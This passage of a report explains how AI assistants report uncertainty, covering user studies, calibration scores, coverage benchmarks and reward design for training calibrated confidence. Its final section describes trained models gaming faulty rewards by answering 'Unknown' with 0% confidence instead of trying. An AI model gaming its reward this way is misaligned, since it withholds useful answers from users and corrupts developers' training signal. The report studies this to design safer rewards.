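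In one model that fits these results well, people treat the verdict as a condition their own estimate must satisfy. Someone who already gives "over 21" a probability of 70% has no reason to change it on hearing that "over 21" is more likely than not. On average, people stopped responding to "over 21" when their initial probability for it was above about 62%, and to "under 21" when that same probability was below about 31%.

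If landlords react the same way, a verdict without a probability could lead them to the wrong decision. Suppose a landlord believes the renovation has a 20% chance of exceeding $21,000. An assistant that puts the chance at 46% could truthfully say that the job will probably stay within budget. The landlord would keep the 20% estimate and decline the $1,500 credit line, which is worth buying if the chance of exceeding the budget is above 30%. Stating the 46% would have shown the landlord that the assistant disagreed.

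Verdicts also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films and could always decline. The researchers picked questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so that following it could not be a sensible way to save effort. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In another, people with AI were right less often than people without it (10% against 28%) but were more confident (an average of 76 out of 100 against 30).

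In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They could therefore expect to gain from answering only if they had more than a 50% chance of being right. In one of these experiments, 843 people took part and were reminded of the payoffs before every question. The payments raised the share of declined questions from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. People with both AI and payments were right only 16% of the time, so they would have earned more by declining every question.

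These figures don't measure how much harm AI advice does in general. The researchers found that stronger models, such as GPT-5.5, often answered most of the questions correctly. The experiments didn't compare plain advice with advice that stated its uncertainty, so we don't know whether a stated 20% would have led people to decline more often.

### What people learn from an AI's probabilities

An assistant's probabilities could also improve the judgements people make without it. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) tested this with 300 novices, who judged whether images of white blood cells showed blast cells, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer.

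After studying 40 examples, participants gave a probability for each of 100 images and learned the right answer each time. For the next 100 images, they saw an AI's prediction after each judgement instead of the right answer. Finally, they judged new images with no help or feedback, and a better Brier score in this stage gave them a higher chance of winning a $4 bonus.

All participants saw predictions from the same image-recognition model, which was right about 94% of the time, but each group of 100 saw a different display:

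- The original probabilities were too cautious for such an accurate model, because its developers had trained it to predict the average probability given by human annotators.
- The recalibrated probabilities matched the model's accuracy, and were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than four fifths of the images.
- The bare classifications said only "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the original, miscalibrated probabilities improved people's calibration. Among people shown those probabilities, the typical gap between the probabilities they stated and the observed frequencies fell from about 25 percentage points to about 20. It stayed at about 25 in the other two groups. The original probabilities had a typical gap of about 19 points, compared with about 7 for the recalibrated ones.

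This happened because the novices were overconfident. They classified about 70% of the images correctly, but nearly half of their probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%. At the start, when people in the original group said 90%, the cell was a blast only about 65% of the time. The recalibrated AI was 94% accurate, so it was right to be certain most of the time, but people with 70% accuracy could not justify the same certainty. The cautious AI's probabilities showed a level of doubt closer to what the novices' own skill warranted. After seeing them, the novices gave fewer extreme probabilities, and when they said 90%, the cell was a blast about 77% of the time, which was still overconfident but much less so.

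People in the original group did not seem to learn which cells were hard to judge. All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts. A statistical correction then removed any overall excess of certainty from each person's judgements. If the original group had learned to reserve their doubt for difficult cells, their corrected judgements should have become more informative than those of the other groups. They improved only slightly, and no more than those of people who had seen bare classifications. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people lowered their certainty about easy and difficult cells alike. That can still improve decisions when the stakes are unequal, even if accuracy stays the same.

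The experiment doesn't show that assistants should understate their confidence. The participants made their final judgements alone, whereas most people who ask an assistant for a forecast want to act on it. An understated probability could lead them to skip a precaution worth taking. The researchers recommend keeping the calibrated probability available and labelling any softened version as a teaching aid. A cautious display might also worsen the judgements of underconfident people. The experiment covered one task in one session, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other judgements.

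An AI's stated confidence can also worsen users' calibration. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people predicted strangers' incomes alone, then with an AI that displayed its confidence, then alone again. Their confidence moved towards the AI's average and stayed there, which worsened calibration for the majority who were already overconfident. Someone who uses a confident assistant every day could become surer of their own guesses without guessing any better.

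### Unequal losses and estimates of quantities

Displaying an AI's confidence improves people's decisions in some experiments. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), for example, it significantly improved their performance. The gains are less consistent than the theory might suggest, but most of these experiments score all right answers equally and all errors equally. Under that scoring, someone with no other knowledge should choose the AI's most likely answer whether its probability is 55% or 95%. The probability can change the best choice only if the person knows something the AI doesn't, can check or decline, or would lose more from one error than from another. An experiment without these features is weak evidence about whether the landlord would benefit from hearing "46%".

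Searches turn up very few experiments that vary the user's losses. The experiment with payments for film questions comes closest, but it changed only the cost of being wrong, not which error was worse. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) studies a medical setting in which a missed disease counts as three times as bad as a false alarm, but it builds that weighting into the adviser. One version of the adviser gave advice almost only to change negative diagnoses to positive ones. That is useful if everyone weighs the two errors the same way, but the study doesn't show whether people who weigh them differently can use the same stated probability well.

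Experiments in which an AI gives its estimate of a quantity as a distribution are almost as rare. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020), 95 people estimated apartment rents before and after seeing a model's estimate, which came with a distribution for some of them. Their pay depended on how close they came to the "true" rent, which the researchers took to be the model's own estimate. The best policy was therefore to copy that estimate, however wide the distribution, so the payoffs could not show whether the distribution helped people decide. Kim and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Snehal Prabhudesai and others on house values, in which quantile dotplots made people slow down and think more analytically about the advice, though this doesn't show that their decisions improved.

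Interviews suggest that people differ on whether they like being given a range. *EUCA* (2021) showed people an AI's house price predictions, such as $650,000 or a range from $638,000 to $662,000. Some liked the range because it left room to negotiate, while others thought a wide range fluctuated too much to trust. A review, *Advice from artificial intelligence*, lists as a question for future research whether to show an AI's confidence as a range or as a rating.

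Larger forecasting experiments do not isolate the effect of stated uncertainty. *AI-augmented predictions* gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. Those who used either of two advanced assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than those who used a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. One of the two assistants was deliberately overconfident, so even flawed advice seems to have helped. However, the advanced assistants differed from the weaker model in other ways besides giving numerical predictions.

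The best single figure to recommend also depends on how closely people follow it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made numerical forecasts, saw advice and then revised their forecasts. They gave the advice a weight of between 0.38 and 0.65, depending on the source and the method of calculation, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. Suppose the borrower's own guess is $20,000 and the assistant recommends $30,500. A borrower who weights the two equally plans for $25,250. That amount has a 68% chance of being enough, compared with 80% for the recommended amount, and raises the expected loss by about 8%. An assistant could try to correct for this by recommending a higher figure, but a borrower who followed the advice exactly would then borrow too much.

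## How can the reported uncertainty be checked, and how good is it now?

The borrower can rely on an 80% quantile only if such figures are enough about 80% of the time. An evaluator can check this by comparing many forecasts with their outcomes. Some checks only involve counting, while others depend on what users stand to lose.

### Coverage

Coverage comes first because it requires only the intervals and the outcomes. If an assistant's intervals have a true coverage of c, the share of hits among n independent questions has a standard error of

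√(c × (1 − c) / n)

At 90% coverage and 100 questions, the standard error is 3 percentage points. A well-calibrated assistant will often score 87% or 93%, so a score of 85% is only weak evidence of overconfidence. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 1 point. An evaluator needs a little over 300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that an assistant's 90% intervals cover only 85% of outcomes. The evaluator needs more if the outcomes are correlated, as when a jump in timber prices raises every bill.

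It also helps to count the misses above and below the intervals separately. Suppose 2% of bills fall below an assistant's 80% intervals and 18% fall above them. Coverage is exactly 80%, but a borrower who treats the top of the range as a 90% quantile will run short 18% of the time instead of the expected 10%.

The same idea extends to whole distributions. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) describes three versions. The stated chances of passing a threshold should match how often outcomes pass it. The share of outcomes below each quantile should match that quantile's level, so 90% of outcomes should fall below the 90% quantile. The percentiles at which outcomes fall within their own forecasts should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) shows by example that a forecast can pass the quantile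 check and fail the other two.

Coverage is easy to game because an assistant can reach 90% without giving any useful answers. For example, it could answer "$0 to $10 million" to nine out of ten questions about renovation costs and "$1 to $2" to the tenth.

### The interval score

The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval from l to u that should miss with probability α, it is

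(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

The distance is zero if the outcome is inside the interval, and lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, which gives the tenfold penalty for misses mentioned earlier. Raising the top of the interval by a dollar adds 1 to the score's width term and takes 10 off the penalty if the bill is above the new top. This lowers the expected score only while the chance of a higher bill is above 10%, so the best top is the 90% quantile. By the same argument, the best bottom is the 10% quantile.

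The table applies the score to three 80% intervals for the renovation, using the running example's belief as the truth.

| Interval | True coverage | Score if the bill is $20,000 | Score if the bill is $41,000 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,500 to $38,000 | 80% | 27,500 | 57,500 | 40,800 |
| $13,600 to $29,400 | 56% | 15,800 | 131,800 | 47,100 |
| $0 to $100,000 | 99.9% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,100 |

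The overconfident interval scores best when the bill is ordinary, but its occasional large penalties make it worse on average. The very wide interval almost never misses, but its expected score is by far the worst.

If scores were computed in dollars, one question about a national budget could outweigh a thousand questions about kitchens. Qin and Andriushchenko apply the formula to logarithms instead, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same at any scale. For a 90% interval, an outcome ten times the upper bound adds about 46 points (with natural logarithms), while the honest 90% interval for the renovation has an expected score of only about 2. A few enormous misses can therefore dominate a model's average score.

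Models can rank differently on score and coverage. In the tests, GPT-5.1's intervals covered slightly fewer outcomes than GPT-5.4's (74.6% against 75.3%) but had a clearly better average score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals were fairly wide but still missed 32% of outcomes.

### Scoring the whole distribution

The interval score depends on only two quantiles. To grade a full distribution, forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) writes in terms of quantiles as

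CRPS = 2 × (average pinball loss over all quantile levels from 0 to 1)

The pinball loss at each level is the loss of a user who needs that quantile, such as the borrower, who needs the 80% quantile. If an assistant gives only a point answer and the evaluator treats it as a distribution with no spread, the CRPS equals the absolute error. The evaluator can therefore score point answers and distributions on the same scale, in dollars.

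If the renovation costs $28,000, the assistant's full distribution scores about $4,600, while the point answer of $20,000 scores $8,000. If it costs exactly $20,000, the distribution scores about $2,400 and the point answer scores zero. On average, the distribution scores about $6,260, compared with $8,680 for the point answer.

With only a few quantiles, an evaluator can approximate the average pinball loss by weighting each quantile's loss by the part of the scale it represents, as *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) does. For the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, the weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. When the bill is $28,000, the losses are about $1,750, $4,000 and $1,000. Doubling their weighted sum gives a CRPS of about $4,300, close to the exact figure.

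The CRPS averages over all quantile levels, so it penalizes tail errors only lightly. The overconfident report with a log-scale deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.5 has an expected CRPS only 5% above the best possible, while its expected 80% interval score is 15% above the best possible. Yet the same report roughly doubles the expected loss of a user for whom a shortfall is 99 times as bad as an overshoot. A developer with many such users should check the high quantiles separately.

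### Murphy diagrams

Averaging losses always involves an assumption about who the users are. Ehm and colleagues propose plotting the losses before averaging them. They call the plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy.

For a yes-or-no event, each point on the horizontal axis represents users with a particular switching point θ, the probability above which a precaution is worthwhile. These users lose θ if they take an unneeded precaution and 1 − θ if they skip a needed one. The curve's height at θ is their average loss when they act on the forecasts.

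In the earlier example, half of 1,000 jobs exceed their budgets. A bold forecaster always states 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, while a cautious one always states 50%. The table shows a few points from their curves, converted to dollars for a precaution that prevents a $5,000 loss. Each figure is the average extra cost per job compared with perfect foresight.

| Switching point | Bold forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
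|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 | $250 |
| 20% | $500 | $500 |
| 50% | $500 | $1,250 |
| 80% | $500 | $500 |
| 90% | $500 | $250 |

Before the conversion to dollars, the area under each curve is half the Brier score, and the bold forecaster has the better score. Unlike a single score, the diagram also shows which users would do worse with the bold forecaster. If one curve were lower everywhere, its forecaster would be better for every user whose losses depend on this event, because every proper score is a weighted average of the curve's heights.

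For a quantile of the renovation's cost, the horizontal axis shows possible budgets instead. The curve for the 80% quantile shows the loss, at each budget, for landlords who act as if the job will exceed the budget whenever that quantile does. The area under the curve is the pinball loss. A set of these curves, one for each quantile, covers landlords with any budget and any cost ratio, so an evaluator doesn't need to know either.

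Curves often cross. In an artificial example, Ehm and colleagues compare a forecaster who always reports the long-run distribution with one who has better information but adds a misplaced second peak, and neither is better for everyone. With real data, chance can also make curves cross or keep them apart, so the authors plot the difference between two curves with 95% bands.

### Confidence across risk thresholds

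For questions like whether moving a wall needs a permit, the user must decide whether to trust an answer at all. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose the Behavioral Alignment Score for this decision. It averages the scores of users with every risk threshold t from 0 to 1. Each user accepts the answer when the model's stated confidence, s, is at least t. A user who accepts gains 1 if the answer is right and loses t/(1 − t) if it is wrong. A user who ignores the model gets 0.

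Averaging over thresholds gives a score of s for a right answer and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s), which is highest at s = p, so honesty is the best policy. A wrong answer costs 1.4 points at a confidence of 90%, 3.6 at 99% and 5.9 at 99.9%. (At 100% the loss would be infinite, so the researchers cap confidence at 99.99%.)

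This severity separates models that have similar calibration errors. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had calibration errors of 68% and 69% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and were about equally good at giving their right answers more confidence than their wrong ones. But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers with near-total confidence. In the paper's four-question illustration, two models both have a calibration error of 0.30 but score 0.32 and −0.45. That illustration is less convincing because it measures calibration by the average gap between confidence and outcome, which rewards exaggeration.

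The heavy penalty for confident errors comes from assuming that every user gains the same amount from a right answer, so a user with a 99% threshold loses 99 times that amount from a wrong one. If a user with threshold t instead gains 1 − t from a right answer and loses t from a wrong one, the thresholds stay the same, but a wrong answer at 99% confidence loses only about 0.5 points. The average score is then half of the model's accuracy minus half of its Brier score. To choose between these versions, an evaluator has to decide whether cautious users matter more because they have more at stake.

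In practice, the score is also highly correlated with log loss, an older score that penalizes confident errors in a similar way. The newer score's main advantage is that zero is what users would score if they ignored the model. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models from the generation of GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. All of them scored below zero on SimpleQA and above zero on multiple-choice medical questions, so a model's confidence can help users on one subject and harm them on another.

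### What an unlabelled number stands for

When an assistant says only "about $20,000", an evaluator can use its past answers and their outcomes to infer which functional it reports, such as the mean or a particular quantile. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting, 2019) gives a method for doing this. If the answers are 60% quantiles, about 60% of outcomes should be at or below them, both overall and within any group the forecaster could have identified in advance, such as jobs with high estimates or jobs that followed an expensive one.

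These groups matter because one overall share can fit several functionals. The mean of the renovation belief is its 60% quantile, but the mean is the 52% quantile for a well-understood job with a log-scale deviation of 0.1 and the 69% quantile for a very uncertain one with a deviation of 1. If the share of bills at or below the answer rises with uncertainty, the assistant is probably reporting means. If it stays near 60%, the assistant is probably reporting a quantile. When all the beliefs are symmetric, the mean and median coincide, so even unlimited data can't show which one the assistant is reporting.

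We also cannot infer the forecaster's loss function from the record. The mean is the best answer under many losses, including squared error, and they all lead to the same reports.

Schmidt and colleagues applied the method to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth from 1969 to 2012. Forecasts made late in the preceding quarter were consistent with a constant 59% quantile, with a standard error of 4 points. For forecasts made around the middle of that quarter, the quantile seemed to shift with the outlook. In the fitted formula, a forecast of 0% growth was roughly a 46% quantile and a forecast of 4% was roughly a 63% quantile, which suggests that the forecasts somewhat exaggerated growth in good times.

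The method assumes that the forecaster's beliefs are right given its information, which is a serious limitation for assistants. If only 35% of bills are at or below the stated figures, the assistant may be reporting a low quantile, or it may believe that renovations cost less than they do.

### Whether the answers agree

An evaluator can tell these explanations apart by comparing the assistant's point answer with its distribution. The evaluator asks for the renovation's cost in one conversation, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of that cost in a second, and for the chance that it exceeds $21,000 in a third. Separate conversations prevent the assistant from adjusting one answer to fit another.

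Suppose the quantiles are $10,500, $20,000 and $38,000. Since $21,000 lies between the 50% and 90% quantiles, the chance of exceeding it must be between 10% and 50%, whatever the shape of the distribution. A reply of 60% would contradict the quantiles. The evaluator can also ask for the chance of exceeding $38,000, which should be 10%. If the point answer matches the 50% quantile across many questions, including skewed ones, it is the median of what the assistant believes, even if those beliefs are wrong.

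*A calibration benchmark for LLM beliefs*, a one-person study of bird classification, used a similar check. The author asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models, in separate sessions, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the size of a genus, a family or an order, then checked whether the answers were consistent. For example, a family can't be smaller than a genus within it. Only two answers strictly broke such rules, both from Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini sometimes gave two levels the same size, but Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 didn't. Calibration error alone would have ranked GPT-4o first, because its constant confidence happened to match its constant accuracy. In *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, which appears to describe the same tests, the author doubts whether the models fully understood the quantile labels.

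Repeating a question is another easy test. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) had models estimate causal effects from synthetic data. On one difficult task the true effect was 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in three runs because it chose a different method of analysis each time. Its 95% intervals scored well in the first run and very badly in the third. A user who saw only one run could not tell how much the estimate depended on the method.

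An evaluator can make these comparisons on the day of the forecast, because none of them requires knowing the outcome. They can reveal contradictions but can't confirm accuracy, because an assistant could double every figure in its cost distribution and be just as coherent.

### How good current models are

Tests of numerical ranges consistently show that models are overconfident, but the degree varies. The tests also use different confidence levels and questions, so the rows below do not rank model generations.

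| Test | Models | Stated level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FermiEval (October 2025) | Small models of 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99% | About 65% on average |
| Population statistics (April 2026) | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, and smaller or older models | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| QuantSightBench (April 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4 and eight others | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |

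QuantSightBench's questions are the closest to what people ask assistants. The 1,000 questions came from news articles and resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, models could search about 320,000 older articles before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 90% intervals that contained the true value 79.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for Grok 4 and 75.3% for GPT-5.4. With 1,000 questions, the shortfall from 90% is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of the top three is uncertain.

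If a model with the right median for the renovation had Gemini's coverage, its 90% interval would run from about $10,700 to $37,500 instead of $8,800 to $45,500. The interval it reported as 90% would really be an 80% interval. The borrower would lose little from an error of that size, but someone relying on the far tail could lose a lot.

Few users name a confidence level in their prompts, and without one, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. Models did widen their ranges on questions where their estimates were less accurate, so the width of a range gives some indication of how accurate the estimate is. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but did little for GPT-5.1.

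Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true value was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was over 100,000. Part of this pattern could come from grouping questions by their true values. If all renovations were like the running example, even a perfect forecaster's 80% intervals would miss every one that cost over $38,000. Grouping questions by the forecast instead would avoid this problem. Some questions also tested knowledge more than foresight. One was how much annual climate finance rich countries had agreed to provide by 2035, and they had announced the answer, $300 billion, in November 2024.

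In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built the FermiEval benchmark from questions that ask for an order of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly changed how often the models' intervals contained the answer. GPT-4o mini's intervals did so 63% of the time at a stated 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The researchers suggest that models reason as if over only part of their own distribution, so even their extreme quantiles fall within that part. This theory fits the results, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

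They then corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, using 500 questions with known answers. For each question, they measured how far the answer fell outside the interval, counting answers inside as negative distances. They moved both ends of every new interval outwards by the distance at the desired percentile. Coverage came close to the stated levels. At 99%, the average interval score across three models fell from 293 to 119, so the improvement in coverage more than made up for the added width.

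Suppose the assistant keeps giving $13,600 to $29,400 as its 80% interval for renovations like this one. With enough past bills, the correction would move each end out by about $4,600, making the interval $9,000 to $34,000. The new interval would cover 80% of bills, but about 14% would be above it and 6% below, so the borrower should not treat its ends as the 10% and 90% quantiles.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figures in the table. It tested models on population statistics such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. More reasoning made intervals wider relative to the estimates but no better calibrated on average. A conformal correction again brought coverage close to the target in most cases. The prompt wording may have made the models look worse than they are. At least one prompt asked for a "95% confidence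 interval", which a model could take to mean the sampling error of a large survey, a much narrower range than its own uncertainty.

These models are no longer the latest. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* dates GPT-5.4 Pro to March 2026, and several generations have followed. *CausalDS* tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on estimates from data instead of forecasts. In 60% of all the models' failures in numerical analysis, the estimate was acceptable but the 95% interval missed the true value. The share was 62% for GPT-6 Astra, which failed least often overall, and 66% for Claude Fable 5.1.

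Yes-or-no forecasts look better. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, 287 questions. Many were threshold questions like the landlord's, such as whether UK growth would exceed 0.6%. The models could research only what was public before 1 July 2026. On the 54 questions that the prediction market Polymarket also covered, the leading models' probabilities scored about as well as the market's. The best three scored slightly higher, but 54 questions are too few to establish a small lead. Even the best model's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of answering 50% every time, partly because the future is hard to predict. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant 50%.

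There seems to be no comparable published test of how well the GPT-6 generation's ranges cover future quantities. Its threshold probabilities may be more reliable than earlier models' ranges, but that compares different tasks as well as different models.

### What nobody can score

All these scores require known outcomes, so tests favor questions that have them. Wang and colleagues, for example, drop any question whose outcome they can't establish. The remaining questions tend to be about published statistics, company results and public events. A model that forecasts growth well may know little about local plumbers, so its test scores may not show how reliable its uncertainty is when a homeowner asks about a bathroom.

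Developers could ask users to report their final bills, but those who went over budget may be the most likely to reply. If 46% of jobs exceed the budget, and people with overruns are twice as likely to report back, 63% of the reported jobs will be overruns. An accurate forecast of a 46% chance of overrun would then look much too low. And if the landlord cancels the job after hearing the estimate, nobody will learn what it would have cost.

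One bill can't show whether the landlord's 46% was right. A bill of $64,000 would be more informative, since the forecast gave only a 1% chance to anything higher. But if an assistant has a million users, thousands of them will get bills that surprising even if its forecasts are perfect.

That leaves the assistant's record on similar jobs, which depends on what counts as similar. Its intervals might contain the final bill for 80% of all renovations, 70% of those in old houses and 85% of those in the landlord's town. No rule determines which figure applies to an old house in that town, and narrower groups contain fewer past bills. With 25 bills, the standard error at 80% coverage is 8 percentage points.

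## How can a model be trained to report distributions?

A conformal correction can widen an assistant's ranges, but it adjusts finished answers and leaves the model as overconfident as before. A developer who wants the model itself to report calibrated probabilities has to change its training. Most attempts use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question several times, a program scores each answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring rule therefore affects how the model learns to report its uncertainty.

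### Why guessing pays

The usual score for maths and factual questions is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Even a wild guess therefore scores better on average than "I don't know", as in the accuracy tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise. If the model also states a confidence, that doesn't affect the score.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with this score. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. The trained model answered 63% of the test questions correctly, and its calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 37 percentage points. That error equals the share of questions it got wrong, as it would if the model stated near certainty every time. On six other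 sets of questions, its calibration error rose from 40 points before training to 46 after.

A penalty for misjudged confidence helps only if its formula favors accurate reports. If the penalty is the absolute gap between confidence and outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 100%, as in the earlier example of a badly designed score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that one recent method uses this type of penalty, although it compares confidence with a smoothed measure of accuracy instead of a single outcome. Smoothing can reduce the overstatement. If the measure were the share of right answers in eight attempts, the same model's best report would be 75%, the median of that share.

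### From unknown stakes to a reward

A developer doesn't know any user's risk threshold, t, but can average over the thresholds users might have. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a training reward this way. They start with one user, who gets 1 if the model answers correctly, −1 if it answers wrongly and 2t − 1 if it abstains. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering is worth 2p − 1 on average, so it beats abstaining exactly when p is above t.

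Next, the model states a confidence, s, with every answer. A simple rule outside the model shows the answer to users whose threshold is at most s and abstains for everyone else. If thresholds run evenly from 0 to 1, the average reward is

right answer: s + (s − s²) = 1 − (1 − s)²

wrong answer: −s + (s − s²) = −s²

In each line, the first term comes from users who see the answer, and the bracketed term comes from users who don't. Both results equal the usual score (1 or 0) minus the squared gap between confidence and outcome. An even spread of unknown users therefore gives the Brier score plus a reward for being right. The expected reward is 2ps − s², which is highest at s = p.

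Stating a confidence s equal to p is also the best policy for any other spread of thresholds, provided there are some users at every level. Raising s from 60% to 61% affects only users with thresholds between those two figures, who now get an answer instead of an abstention. They gain on average if p is above their threshold and lose if it is below. Raising s therefore benefits users overall until s reaches p, and any further increase harms them.

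The spread of users' thresholds changes the penalty for each mistake. Wu and colleagues' second version gives most weight to users who would accept almost any answer and users who want near certainty. The weight at threshold t is proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), cut off just short of 0 and 1. When s rises past a user's threshold, the reward for a right answer rises by 2(1 − t) and the reward for a wrong one falls by 2t. Multiplying by the weight turns these into 2/t and 2/(1 − t), and adding them up over thresholds gives logarithms of s and 1 − s. The table compares the two rewards, with cut-offs at 1% and 99% for the second.

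| Answer and stated confidence | Even spread (Brier-type) | Weight at the extremes (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 50% | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Right, 90% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Wrong, 50% | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Wrong, 90% | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Wrong, 99% | −0.98 | −1.00 |

Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 90% to 99% doubles the loss under the logarithmic reward but increases it by only about a fifth under the Brier-type reward.

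### Announced thresholds and stated confidence

Kalai and colleagues proposed what seems a simpler method, telling the model the user's threshold and letting it decide whether to answer. Wu and colleagues tried this first, giving a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters a random threshold t with each maths problem. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

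After training, the model still abstained about equally often at every threshold, much as untrained models do when told the stakes. It abstained too much even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and it still gave some wrong answers at a threshold of 100%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise from rewarding a different policy on each example. These were preliminary runs of 60 training steps, so a longer run or a larger model might do better.

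Stated confidence worked much better. The researchers tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. They measured the ratio of right to wrong answers, first when the model answered every problem and then on average over all thresholds, and took the logarithm of the improvement. The last two columns below convert their results back into ratios.

| Model | Accuracy | Log-scale gain | Right per wrong, all answers | Right per wrong, averaged over thresholds |
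|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, right-or-wrong reward | 36% | 0.101 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, Brier-type reward | 40% | 0.802 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Same reward, confidence stated per step | 39% | 0.806 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, logarithmic reward | 36% | 1.097 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 68% | 0.207 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The paper's headline comparison is 0.806 for the small model against 0.207 for GPT-5. The small model's score comes from a version that states a confidence for each step of its solution and multiplies those confidences together. GPT-5 was not trained on this reward, only prompted to state its confidence. The small model had learned to tell its good answers from its bad ones unusually well, but GPT-5 would still have given a user more right answers per wrong one.

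### Models that answer wrongly on purpose

Damani and colleagues had already arrived at the Brier-type reward in a different way. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a Brier penalty to the usual score for correctness. The correctness score is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could write nonsense, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score every time. When both are used, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), or p², so answers that are more likely to be right always have a higher expected reward.

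This balance is easy to upset. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, an honest model's expected reward is p(2p − 1), where p is its chance of being right. This is negative when p is below 50%, so a model with a 40% chance of being right would score higher by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Adding an ordinary logarithmic score to the reward for correctness has the same effect when p is below about 65%.

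In July 2026, Tan and colleagues tested whether models would find this loophole. They trained three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using many rewards. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, Qwen 2.5 3B, on a modified HotpotQA.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
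| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The faulty rewards did the most damage, proportionally, on hard questions, where giving up increased the model's reward the most. The model sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence, when a user with a 30% threshold would have wanted the answer that had a 40% chance of being right. On one set of maths problems, the double penalty hardly affected accuracy, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the fault.

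Tan and colleagues also prove that, apart from a fixed bonus for being right, the safe rewards are exactly those that come from averaging over users' thresholds, as Wu and colleagues do. So assuming that users differ in their stakes, which was first a way to handle not knowing those stakes, also preserves the model's incentive to answer correctly.

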